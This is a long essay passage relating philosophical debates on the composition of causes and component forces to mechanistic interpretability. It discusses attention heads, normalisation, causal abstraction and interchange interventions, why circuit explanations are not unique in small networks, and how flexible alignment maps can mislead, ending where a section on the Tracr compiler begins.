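In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill distinguishes two ways in which causes act together. In the first, which he calls the composition of causes, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, so anyone who knows what each cause does alone can calculate what they do together. For example, if one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Chemistry illustrates the second way. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and a chemist who knew both gases thoroughly would still need an experiment to find out what their compound is like.

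Whether parts compose depends on which effect we measure. The weight of water is the sum of the weights of its hydrogen and oxygen, but its other properties are not sums of theirs. In the four-unit network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ compose in their effect on the sum but not in their effect on the output, because the threshold comes after the addition. A single kind of cause can also stop composing as its quantity increases. In Mill's example, a certain quantity of heat expands a body, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it.

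Mill also describes a reservoir that a stream fills and a drain empties. When the two balance, the water level stays constant, but Mill holds that each still has its full effect, as if the drain had run for half an hour and then the stream for another half hour. In a footnote, he concedes that the flow through the drain depends on the water pressure and dismisses this as irrelevant to the principle. But the dependence matters when describing what the drain does. Suppose the reservoir starts with 100 litres and the drain removes water at a rate of one tenth of the current volume per minute. With no stream, the drain removes just under 100 litres in an hour. With a stream of 10 litres a minute, the volume stays at 100 litres and the drain removes 600 litres in an hour. The drain obeys the same law in both cases but removes about six times as much water when the stream is running.

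A component of a trained network, such as an attention head, has the same weights whether it runs in isolation or in the intact network, so it computes the same function of its inputs. Its output can still differ because its inputs differ. Studying a head's weights can establish that it would copy a name if it attended to one, but finding out whether it does so requires running the intact network.

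### Whether component forces exist

Mill assumed that both forces really act on the moving body. Cartwright (1983) denies this in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, using the example of two particles that have both mass and electric charge. Newton's law gives a gravitational force of $Gmm'/r^2$ between them, and Coulomb's law gives an electric force proportional to $qq'/r^2$. Physicists add the two to get the resultant force, which determines how each particle accelerates. Cartwright argues that this addition happens only in the calculation ("Nature does not 'add' forces") and that only the resultant exists. Neither law gives the size of the resultant. Cartwright infers that laws of this kind cannot be both explanatory and true. To explain complicated cases, a law must keep the same form in every combination of forces, but to be true, it would have to describe the force that actually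 occurs, which changes with the combination.

Cartwright argues for this partly by criticising Mill. She points out that a body travelling northeast never travels due north, so no northward motion can be part of its motion. A body pulled equally hard to the left and right does not move at all, yet on Mill's account it has moved several feet each way. Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, replies that this misreads Mill, who held that each cause exerts its full influence, not that each separate outcome occurs. The law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies and does not by itself predict any motion. Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, agrees with Cartwright's conclusion but objects that her examples concern motions rather than forces. Even if the separate motions are not parts of the actual motion, the separate forces could still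 be parts of the resultant force.

In a 1981 reply to an earlier version of Cartwright's essay, Lewis Creary took the opposite view, that the component forces are real and the resultant is a mathematical fiction. He separated laws of causal influence, which give the force each source exerts, from laws of causal action, which give the result when those forces act together. Cartwright finds this plausible for forces but objects that most sciences have no general law of action. For example, Fick's law describes how a substance spreads through a liquid when its concentration is uneven. Uneven temperature also makes the substance move, and the term physicists add to Fick's law to account for this does not work for other combinations of causes.

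This objection helps show where addition can be trusted in a transformer, though only by analogy, since none of these philosophers discusses neural networks. A transformer adds the outputs of its attention heads as vectors. This rule holds on every input because the designers built it into the architecture, so at this step Creary has the general law that Cartwright demands. The next layer applies non-linear functions to the sum, and there is no general rule for working out its response to the sum from its responses to the separate terms.

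Wilson's own argument against component forces is that they would give every acceleration two complete causes. If the components and the resultant both exist and are distinct, the resultant is enough to produce the acceleration by Newton's second law, and the components together are also enough because forces add. Wilson finds it implausible that this is true of moving bodies in general. One possible reply is that the resultant is just the components taken together, as a long rod is two shorter rods placed end to end. Wilson rejects this because a component can be larger than the resultant or point in a different direction, which no ordinary part can do.

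So either the component forces or the resultant force must be rejected, and Wilson rejects the components. The usual form of the second law, $F = ma$, contains only one force, and people often feel only one, as when a spinning fairground ride pins them to its wall. Arm wrestling is harder to explain without component forces. When two wrestlers are evenly matched, the resultant force on each hand is zero both before and during the contest, but they feel pressure only once it starts. Wilson answers that changes in the positions of their body parts and in potential energy could account for the feeling. Component forces are therefore not the only possible explanation, though Wilson only sketches the alternative.

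Wilson's argument does not apply to attention heads. If one head adds 3 to a logit and another adds $-2$, the network computes these two values and then their sum. The heads cause the sum, and the sum causes what happens later, so the later events have one chain of causes rather than two complete sets of causes. Wilson rejects a similar chain for forces, arguing that a force acting alone can accelerate a body directly and so should also be able to when other forces are present. A head has no such direct route, because even when it is the only head running, its output reaches later layers through the residual stream.

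### Two heads writing to one logit

If these two heads are the only components that affect the logit on some prompt, and we ignore normalisation for now, their combined effect is $+1$. Heads that wrote $+5$ and $-4$, $+1$ and $0$, or any of infinitely many other pairs would give the same total, so the total alone gives no reason to prefer one pair to another.

Massin, in *The Composition of Forces*, addresses the same difficulty for forces with residualism, the view that the resultant is what remains of the component forces after their opposing parts cancel. If Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with 20 newtons while Juliet pulls him back with 10, the resultant is 10 newtons towards the cliff. Dividing each force by the resultant would make Tybalt's share of responsibility 20/10 and Juliet's $-10/10$, but Massin argues that a share cannot be negative or greater than one. On residualism,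 10 newtons of Tybalt's push cancel Juliet's pull and the other 10 are the resultant, so Tybalt is wholly responsible for Romeo's fall. Juliet's pull makes a difference to the acceleration but does not contribute to it.

By the same reasoning, the head that writes $+3$ is wholly responsible for the final $+1$, and the head that writes $-2$ contributes nothing. That would be an odd way to describe the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, whose role is to push a score down. Massin's distinction also has physical support that it lacks in the network. When two horses pull a barge from opposite banks of a canal, the parts of their pulls that cancel put the barge under tension, which an instrument can measure. In the residual stream, $+3$ and $-2$ leave the same value for this logit as $+1$ and $0$, so a component that reads only the total receives the same input whether or not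 any cancellation took place.

The barge raises another problem. The horses pull at an angle to each other, and each pull can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways. Massin chooses the split in which one piece of each pull lies along the resultant and the other at right angles to it. These pieces depend on what else is acting, so a horse pulling alone exerts one undivided force, which acquires pieces only when the second horse starts to pull. This may be acceptable in an account of who moved the barge, but it is a poor way to describe what an attention head computes, because the description of one head would change whenever another head's output changed.

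Dethier's *Forces in a true and physical sense* offers a criterion that suits networks better. Infinitely many sets of forces predict the same motion for a single body, but real forces come from interactions between bodies, so sets that agree about one body can disagree about others. When Uranus departed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but Simon Newcomb objected that any such planet would also have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways astronomers did not observe. Dethier concludes that the component forces are the real ones and that Newtonian physics gives no reason to count the total as a further cause. Forster's *Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics* (1988) also argues, against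 Cartwright, that Newtonian forces are not merely conventional.

In a transformer, the layers between two heads can play the role of the other bodies. If the head writing $+3$ is in layer 5 and the head writing $-2$ is in layer 9, layers 6 to 8 read a stream that contains the $+3$ without the $-2$. If the heads wrote $+1$ and $0$ instead, their sum would still be $+1$, but layers 6 to 8 would receive a different input and might respond differently. This evidence is missing when both heads are in the same layer, because the network adds their outputs before any later component reads them.

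Comparing prompts helps in that case, but only up to a point. Let $a$ and $b$ be two features of a prompt, each either present (1) or absent (0). Suppose that one head writes $3a$ and the other writes $-2b$, so that the total is $3a - 2b$. The total is 1 when both features are present, 3 when only $a$ is present, and $-2$ when only $b$ is. If we assume that one head responds only to $a$ and the other only to $b$, their outputs must have the form

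$$3a + c \quad\text{and}\quad -2b - c$$

for some constant $c$. If we also assume that each head writes nothing when its feature is absent, $c$ is zero and only the original pair remains.

The totals cannot confirm these assumptions about the heads, because a network in which one head computed all of $3a - 2b$ and the other always wrote zero would give the same total as the original on every prompt. A researcher can distinguish the two networks by recording each head's output or by intervening on one head. When both features are present, setting the first head's output to zero changes the total to $-2$ in the original network and to 0 in the alternative.

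The separate computations therefore favour $+3$ and $-2$ over the other pairs as an account of what these two heads wrote. Both values occur in the same intact run, so they also satisfy copresence. But this does not establish that heads are the right units of explanation. The head that writes $+3$ might get $+2$ by attending to one token and $+1$ by attending to another, and a researcher could also treat the two heads as a single component that writes $+1$.

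### Conditions for taking a system apart

To study a part separately, a researcher needs the rest of the system to have little influence on it. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called systems that roughly meet this condition nearly decomposable. Their connections are much stronger within subsystems than between them, so over short periods each subsystem behaves almost as it would alone. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the temperature within a room evens out quickly, while heat passes slowly between rooms.

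Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, retell Simon's argument that such systems should be common. Two watchmakers are often interrupted. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever she stops. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies and then joins them, so she loses only one sub-assembly when interrupted. Simon concludes that stable complex systems are likely to consist of parts that are themselves stable. One objection is that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece. Povich and Craver reply that networks of loosely connected modules also withstand random damage better. They add that some mechanisms have no such modules, such as regular networks of simple nodes.

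Each component of a transformer can take input from all earlier ones, so the architecture does not make the network nearly decomposable. Training might still leave most of these connections weak, so researchers have to measure whether a trained network is nearly decomposable. The indirect-object circuit gives some reason to doubt it, because the task also depends on MLP layers that the circuit does not include.

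William Wimsatt, another philosopher of biology, asked when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. As Povich and Craver report the idea, a property of a whole is an aggregate if it meets these conditions:

- It stays the same when the parts change places.
- It changes linearly when someone adds or removes parts.
- It survives taking the whole apart and putting it back together.
- It does not depend on interactions between the parts.

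The concentration of a fluid nearly meets all four conditions, but mechanisms do not, because how their parts are organised matters. For example, two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, which neither toothpick can do alone.

A logit meets the conditions only if we hold the heads' outputs fixed. The values $+3$ and $-2$ then have the same total in any order or grouping. But a later head computes its output from a stream that earlier heads have changed. Suppose the second head writes $-2$ because it reads the first head's output and subtracts two thirds of it. If we remove the first head, the second head writes 0, and the logit falls from 1 to 0. The $+3$ is the amount the first head added in the intact run, and the drop of 1 is the net effect of removing it, including the second head's response.

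*Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describes how biologists try to explain organised systems. Decomposition divides the task into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part of the system. Wang and colleagues follow this strategy when they assign the steps of choosing a name to groups of heads. The strategy works best when a part's operation depends mainly on the part itself. In what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, the parts influence one another so strongly that the organisation of the whole helps determine what each does. An isolated part may then perform an operation that it does not perform in the working system, as can happen with the backup heads.

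### Wholes as real as their parts

In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, Piccinini argues that a whole can have effects without duplicating those of its parts, even if the parts explain what the whole does. He rejects the view that parts are more fundamental than wholes. On his account, a whole is what stays the same through certain changes in its parts, as a ship remains the same ship when its crew replaces a few planks. The whole's properties are aspects of its parts' properties. Together, the planks do everything the ship does, along with many things it does not do, such as holding one another in place.

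This gives a natural description of the logit. Replacing $+3$ and $-2$ with $+5$ and $-4$ leaves the total at $+1$ and doesn't change anything that depends only on the total. We can cite the total to explain the model's final answer, but we must cite the heads to explain how the model reached that total. Piccinini also holds that a full explanation requires the mechanisms at every level, so we still need an account of the heads even if our account of the total is correct.

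Piccinini's account allows wholes to have many levels of parts, and mechanists usually arrange these levels in a hierarchy. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* challenges the assumption that a mechanism has one correct hierarchy. Investigators assign a function to the whole and use it to decide which parts matter. Galen thought that the heart separated clean blood from waste-carrying blood, so he thought its central wall was a filter. William Harvey compared the heart to a pump, which made its muscles the relevant parts. If functions reflect the investigator's perspective, as Craver and others hold, the levels that investigators derive from them must too.

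The paper's main example is ephaptic coupling in the brain. Neurons mostly signal to one another across synapses, the junctions between cells, and an account of synaptic signalling places individual neurons on a lower level than the populations they form. But the activity of many neurons also creates an electric field that can influence when a single neuron fires, so something the population produces acts on one of its members. Many mechanists allow causes to act only between things on the same level. On that view, the field and the neuron would have to be on the same level, which does not fit the synaptic hierarchy.

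A defender of the single hierarchy could divide the field into contributions from individual neurons, so that neurons act only on neurons. This reply has some force because electric fields add. But it removes the conflict between levels by no longer treating the field as a unit, and an investigator may need that unit to explain why the neuron fired. Either way, the example shows only that dividing the brain by function need not produce the same levels as dividing it by size or containment, and it does not cast doubt on whether neurons or fields exist.

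### Dividing by the length of the whole

The overall size of the residual stream vector also affects each part's contribution. Before a component reads the stream, a transformer normalises it, rescaling the vector to a standard size. Models use somewhat different formulas, the simplest of which divides the vector by its length. Two heads that each write a vector with two coordinates are enough to illustrate the effect.

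| Heads running | Sum of their outputs | Length | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | $(3, 0)$ | 3 | $(1, 0)$ |
| Second only | $(0, 4)$ | 4 | $(0, 1)$ |
| Both | $(3, 4)$ | 5 | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |

The heads compose as Mill's forces do before the division, but not after it, because the separate results add up to $(1, 1)$ while the joint result is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first head writes $(3, 0)$ whether it runs alone or with the second, but this produces 1 in the first coordinate when it runs alone and 0.6 when both run. The effect of a head's output can therefore change while the output stays the same, even if the head takes no input from the other.

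Ablation can mislead for the same reason. The second head writes nothing to the first coordinate and affects it only through the length of the whole vector. But removing the head raises that coordinate from 0.6 to 1, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head suppresses whatever the coordinate represents.

Isolation can also make a weak component look strong. If the first head wrote $(0.3, 0)$ instead of $(3, 0)$, its first coordinate after division would still be 1 when it ran alone. With the second head present, it would be

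$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.07.$$

How much this matters depends on where the division happens. If the network computes its logits directly from the divided vector, without adding constants, dividing by a positive number changes the gaps between the logits but not which one is highest. A division earlier in the network changes the input to non-linear components, which may then compute something different.

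A researcher can make the heads' contributions add up again by holding the divisor at its value from the intact run, much as Halpern's definition of causation holds other variables at their actual values. Dividing each output by 5 gives $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, which sum to the joint result. These are the amounts each head supplied to the normalised vector in that run. They do not predict the effect of removing a head, because the divisor depends on both heads.

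## Formal results and complete counts in very small networks

A researcher who finds a circuit in a large model cannot rule out that the search missed others. In a very small network, the researcher can list and test every candidate. If several pass, the problem is in the test rather than the search. Such counts need an exact definition of when a network carries out an algorithm, which many researchers take from the theory of causal abstraction.

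### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and translates the group's activations into that variable's values. Some neurons may belong to no group. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening on a group of neurons always has the same result, after translation, as the matching intervention on the algorithm.

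In the standard intervention, called an interchange intervention, the experimenter patches one group's activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree. For swaps of a single variable it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)\sim P}\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\tau(L_{s\to b}) = H_{s\to b}\right\}\right]$$

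Here $L_{s\to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ when the aligned neurons take the values they have on source $s$, and $H_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The function $\tau$ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, and $P$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the pairs. The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

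Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and compares the two results. Suppose the first pair in the base input matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. If the experimenter replaces the result of the second check with the result from a source input whose second pair matches, the algorithm's answer becomes True. The network's answer should also become True when the experimenter replaces the values of the neurons aligned with the second check with their values from the source input. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, few enough for a computer to try them all. Geiger and colleagues did this for a network whose weights they had set by hand, and it matched the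 algorithm on every swap.

The four-unit network from earlier is small enough to score by hand. Its working units are $h_1$ and $h_2$, $h_3$ is an idle backup, and $h_4$ has no effect. The candidate algorithm stores the input in a variable $m$ and then outputs $m$, so after any swap of $m$ the output should equal the source input. When the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and the network is always right, so the table shows only the two cases where they differ.

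| Units aligned with $m$ | Base 0, source 1 (should give 1) | Base 1, source 0 (should give 0) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| $h_1$, $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| $h_4$ | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| all four | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Of the 16 possible sets of units, only the last two in the table score 100% under interchange interventions. In isolation, 14 of the 16 reproduce the network's behaviour, since any set with at least one of the first three units does so. Interchange interventions are therefore a much stricter test. But the pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ fails it, even though these two units produce all of the intact network's output, because setting both to 0 during a run on input 1 activates the backup unit $h_3$. The two sets that pass both include $h_3$, which is idle in the intact network, and differ only in whether they include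 $h_4$. The table also shows that an alignment with no merit can score 50%.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A perfect score shows that, on the inputs tested, the aligned neurons together control the output as the algorithm predicts. Some neurons in the group may still contribute nothing, and a different group could score as well.

The score also doesn't show independently what the neurons represent. In Geiger and colleagues' procedure, the researcher runs an input through both models and labels a group's activations with the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. The labels therefore come from the hypothesis, and the experiment can only contradict them. Sometimes a contradiction appears before any swap. For example, the unit $h_3$ is 0 on both inputs while $m$ is 0 on one and 1 on the other, so no translation from $h_3$ to $m$ exists.

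*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two causal models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without showing where the network represents each variable of the algorithm. A constructive abstraction specifies these locations through its alignment, so any ambiguity in the alignment leaves the locations ambiguous too.

Scores below 100% are harder to interpret, because an average can hide a swap that fails every time. Geiger and colleagues mention using the largest discrepancy instead. But requiring a perfect match may rule out a useful explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that included this error would match the network perfectly. The simple one may still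 explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresented that pair.

### Listing every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard asked whether the usual criteria pick out exactly one explanation, a property called identifiability. They trained very small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Here, an explanation is a sequence of logic gates, and the networks were small enough that the researchers could list all the incompatible candidates.

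They examined two ways of searching. In "where-then-what", the researcher first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out which gates it implements. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that causally aligns with it. Neither strategy gave a unique answer at either step. With the first, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with it in several places.

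The four-unit network showed that there can be several circuits and several places. A hand-built network for XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows that there can also be several interpretations. Let $u$ be 1 if at least one input is 1, $v$ be 1 if both are, and the output be 1 if $u - v$ is at least 0.5.

| Inputs equal to 1 | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
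| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network can be read in eight ways, all correct on every input. In the natural reading, $u$ computes OR, $v$ computes AND, and the output is "$u$ and not $v$". This assumes that a high activation means "true", which the network does not determine. If a low value of $u$ means "true" instead, $u$ computes NOR and the output gate changes to match. Each of the two units can be labelled either way, which gives four readings. The combination $u = 0$, $v = 1$ never occurs, so the output gate in the natural reading could equally be "exactly one of $u$ and $v$". The same choice of gate exists under each labelling, which doubles the count to eight.

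Interchange interventions reduce the number of readings to four. Running the network on two 1s while inserting the value of $u$ from a run on two 0s produces the missing combination of $u$ and $v$. The output is 0, as "$u$ and not $v$" predicts, while the rival gate predicts 1. The four remaining readings differ only in labelling, and it is reasonable to regard them as one explanation in different notation. However, the intervention shows how the output unit would respond to a state that no intact run produces, and the two gates describe intact runs equally accurately.

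Several algorithms can also fit this network. In one, the hidden layer computes XOR in a single step, stores the answer in one variable, and passes it on. Aligning that variable with $u$ and $v$ together gives a perfect score, because swapping both units always transfers the source's answer. Any layer through which all the information passes would also score perfectly, so the score is very weak evidence of how the network computes XOR. The algorithm with OR and AND is more informative because it predicts what happens when the experimenter swaps $u$ alone.

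### One XOR network, tested four ways

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author unruly abstractions, examines the problem in one network trained on XOR. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Its ten connections have 1,024 subsets, so a full search is easy. With three neurons in each hidden layer, the network would have 18 connections and 262,144 subsets.

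The search replicated Méloux and colleagues' result. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs when isolated, and many of these sets did not contain one another. Each set worked with several sets of connections. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections did not narrow the options to one, because more than one circuit had the fewest.

More demanding comparisons of outputs did little to separate the candidate circuits. The author added noise to the inputs and then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10). The two leading sets of neurons, numbered 34 and 44, remained too close to separate. In a second network trained with almost no noise, the candidates differed more, but the two tests ranked them differently. Set 44 withstood noise better than set 47 but did worse on the distant inputs. Some circuits even outperformed the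 full network under noise, which counts against them as explanations of that network. The ranking of circuits thus depended on the amount of noise used in training, even though this did not change the answers on the four ordinary inputs.

The author next intervened on individual neurons. When the inserted values were within the normal range, set 34 matched the full network slightly better than set 44. Most candidates passed when extreme values were inserted inside the circuit, so this test did little to distinguish them. They probably passed because tanh, the neurons' activation function, flattens out at both ends. Outside the circuit, normal values had little effect, but extreme values made every candidate fail. The author interprets this as a sign that the circuit's boundary leaks, but it is weak evidence about normal operation because the neurons do not take such extreme values without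 intervention.

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole circuit as one component and everything else as its environment. The experimenter chooses a clean input and a corrupted one, then copies activations between the two runs to get four scores.

| Score | Activations copied | Inserted into | Result that counts in the circuit's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Circuit, clean | Corrupted run | The clean output returns |
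| Necessity | Circuit, corrupted | Clean run | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Environment, clean | Corrupted run | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Environment, corrupted | Clean run | The clean output remains |

The tests for necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment. With ordinary activation patching, the necessity test holds the corrupted circuit fixed and lets the environment's activations change in response, while the completeness test holds the environment at its clean values and lets the circuit's activations change.

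Several sets of neurons had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only set 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence. The tests that manipulated the environment therefore separated candidates that had tied on the tests that manipulated the circuit.

The four-unit network shows why the environment matters. Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. The unit $h_1$ alone passes the sufficiency test but fails the completeness test, because a clean $h_2$ in the environment restores the output without it. The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ passes the tests for sufficiency, completeness and independence. It fails only the necessity test, because $h_3$ restores the output when both are corrupted. Adding $h_3$ to the circuit gives perfect scores on all four tests, so a researcher who picks the circuit with the highest total would again include the idle backup. The completeness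 test does not activate $h_3$ because it holds that unit at its clean value of 0.

Set 34 ranked first among the sets of neurons, but all its leading sets of connections scored the same. One would expect this if the experimenter overwrites the same neurons in the same full network each time, because the choice of connections then does not affect the experiment. The author suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here and proposes studying the weights directly.

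### Maps that can match any algorithm

So far each variable has corresponded to a group of whole neurons, but trained networks often mix several variables in the same neurons. If one neuron carries $a + b$ and another carries $a - b$, neither carries $a$ alone, but half their sum equals $a$. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow the experimenter to apply a reversible map to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then reverse the map. In distributed alignment search, the experimenter trains this map to make the network's output after each swap match the algorithm's.

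Aligning an algorithm with a network can require more than grouping neurons. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, researchers could not align the hierarchical equality algorithm with groups of neurons in a trained network, but they could align it after rotating the activations. A rotation changes the axes used to measure the activations but preserves all distances and angles.

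Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
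- The order of the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the result intuitive. Since the activations identify the input, the map can convert them into the values the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, the map can convert the swapped coordinates into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. An unrestricted map can treat each combination of base and source as a separate case, like an entry in a table, as long as it remains reversible.

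The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In a small network for hierarchical equality, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%.

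They repeated the experiment with indirect-object sentences on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening of the sentence. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the problem occurs in more networks than the theorem covers.

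An untrained model has no learned mechanism for identifying indirect objects, so the trained map must do much of the computation itself, using the model's activations as a record of the input. A perfect score is then evidence about the network and the map combined, and provides little evidence of what the network does without the map.

The method failed in some cases. One proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality just copied the first shape, and its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small to learn it. More importantly, a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. A map that captured a general mechanism for tracking names should have worked on the new names too.

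### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to limit which maps count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. It connects the issue to an old dispute in philosophy, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation on a loose enough definition. If every relabelling of an object's states is allowed, the claim that the object computes something becomes uninformative.

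Linear maps are the usual choice. One argument for them is that later parts of a system can easily use linearly available information, so a linear map is less likely to compute something the system cannot. The evidence is mixed. The same paper cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, though in 2025 it reported no known examples of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly.

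In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps gave more plausible results than non-linear ones. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but acknowledge that they cannot formalize the intuition. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

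A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linearity is not a sufficient safeguard. In its thought experiment, a language model gains an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so like $h_4$ it cannot affect anything. A rotation can join this neuron with a direction elsewhere in the same layer that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

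Some invented numbers make the trick visible. Let the inert neuron $g$ be $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman", and let $n$ be the activation along the number direction, with a positive value producing "are" and a negative one "is". Both subjects are singular, so $n = -0.5$ for each. The rotated coordinates are $(g+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(g-n)/\sqrt{2}$. If the experimenter takes the first from the "woman" sentence and keeps the second from the "man" sentence, converting back gives

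$$n' = \frac{(1 - 0.5) - (-1 + 0.5)}{2} = 0.5.$$

The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs plural after feminine subjects. In the intact model, $n$ is $-0.5$ for both sentences, and changing $g$ alone has no effect. The map has turned the difference in gender into a difference along a direction that the model uses for something else.

*Parasite Features* found such combinations in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The direction that separates the inputs and the direction that steers the output can both be active in the same intact run. But copresence also requires them to act together, and here they do so only during the swap. The main difficulty is deciding when two directions are independent, which *Parasite Features* acknowledges is hard to define for a deep network. Independence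 is easy to establish in the invented case because the neuron has no outgoing weights.

Restricting the map therefore needs support from other evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The inert neuron meets the first condition but fails the second. A researcher could discover this by changing the neuron alone, without the rotation that links it to the verb.

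### From toy networks to language models

"Unruly abstractions" argues that a tiny XOR network is the easiest possible case, so a method that fails there is unreliable. This is right about guarantees, because one network with two passing explanations is enough to refute the claim that a criterion always selects one. But one example doesn't show how often such ties occur in other networks, and there are reasons to expect both fewer and more of them in large models.

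Two binary inputs have four combinations, so there are only $2^4 = 16$ possible Boolean functions, and a circuit that computed one of them at random would match XOR one time in sixteen. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on many more inputs and measured logit gaps, which should make an accidental match far less likely. But redundancy does not depend on coincidence, since backup heads in GPT-2 small can stand in for other heads on any number of sentences. Chen and colleagues question whether circuits are unique in language models too.

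The results on alignment maps need less extrapolation because Sutter and colleagues obtained some of them in language models. Those models were small, but larger ones are not obviously less affected, because their longer activation vectors give a map more directions to combine.

Researchers can test an explanation of a larger model on new inputs, because a language task has an almost unlimited supply of sentences that played no part in the search. They cannot do this with a Boolean network for XOR once they have tried all four inputs. The map that Sutter and colleagues tested had looked perfect until they tried it on unfamiliar names. Such a test can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but a parasite feature could still pass if the same two directions separate the new inputs and steer the output.

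## Tests on networks whose true circuit is known

Researchers do not know the true circuit in an ordinary trained network. They can measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the network's output, but several circuits may do so equally well. If they build a network to use a particular circuit, they can compare the proposed circuit with the true one, component by component. They build such networks by compiling a program into weights, training a network under penalties that force it to follow a chosen algorithm, or setting the weights of a very small network by hand.

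### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a language whose instructions match what transformer components can do. Elementwise instructions compute a new value at each position from values already stored there, as MLPs do. Select-aggregate instructions choose the positions that meet a condition and average a value over them, as attention heads do.

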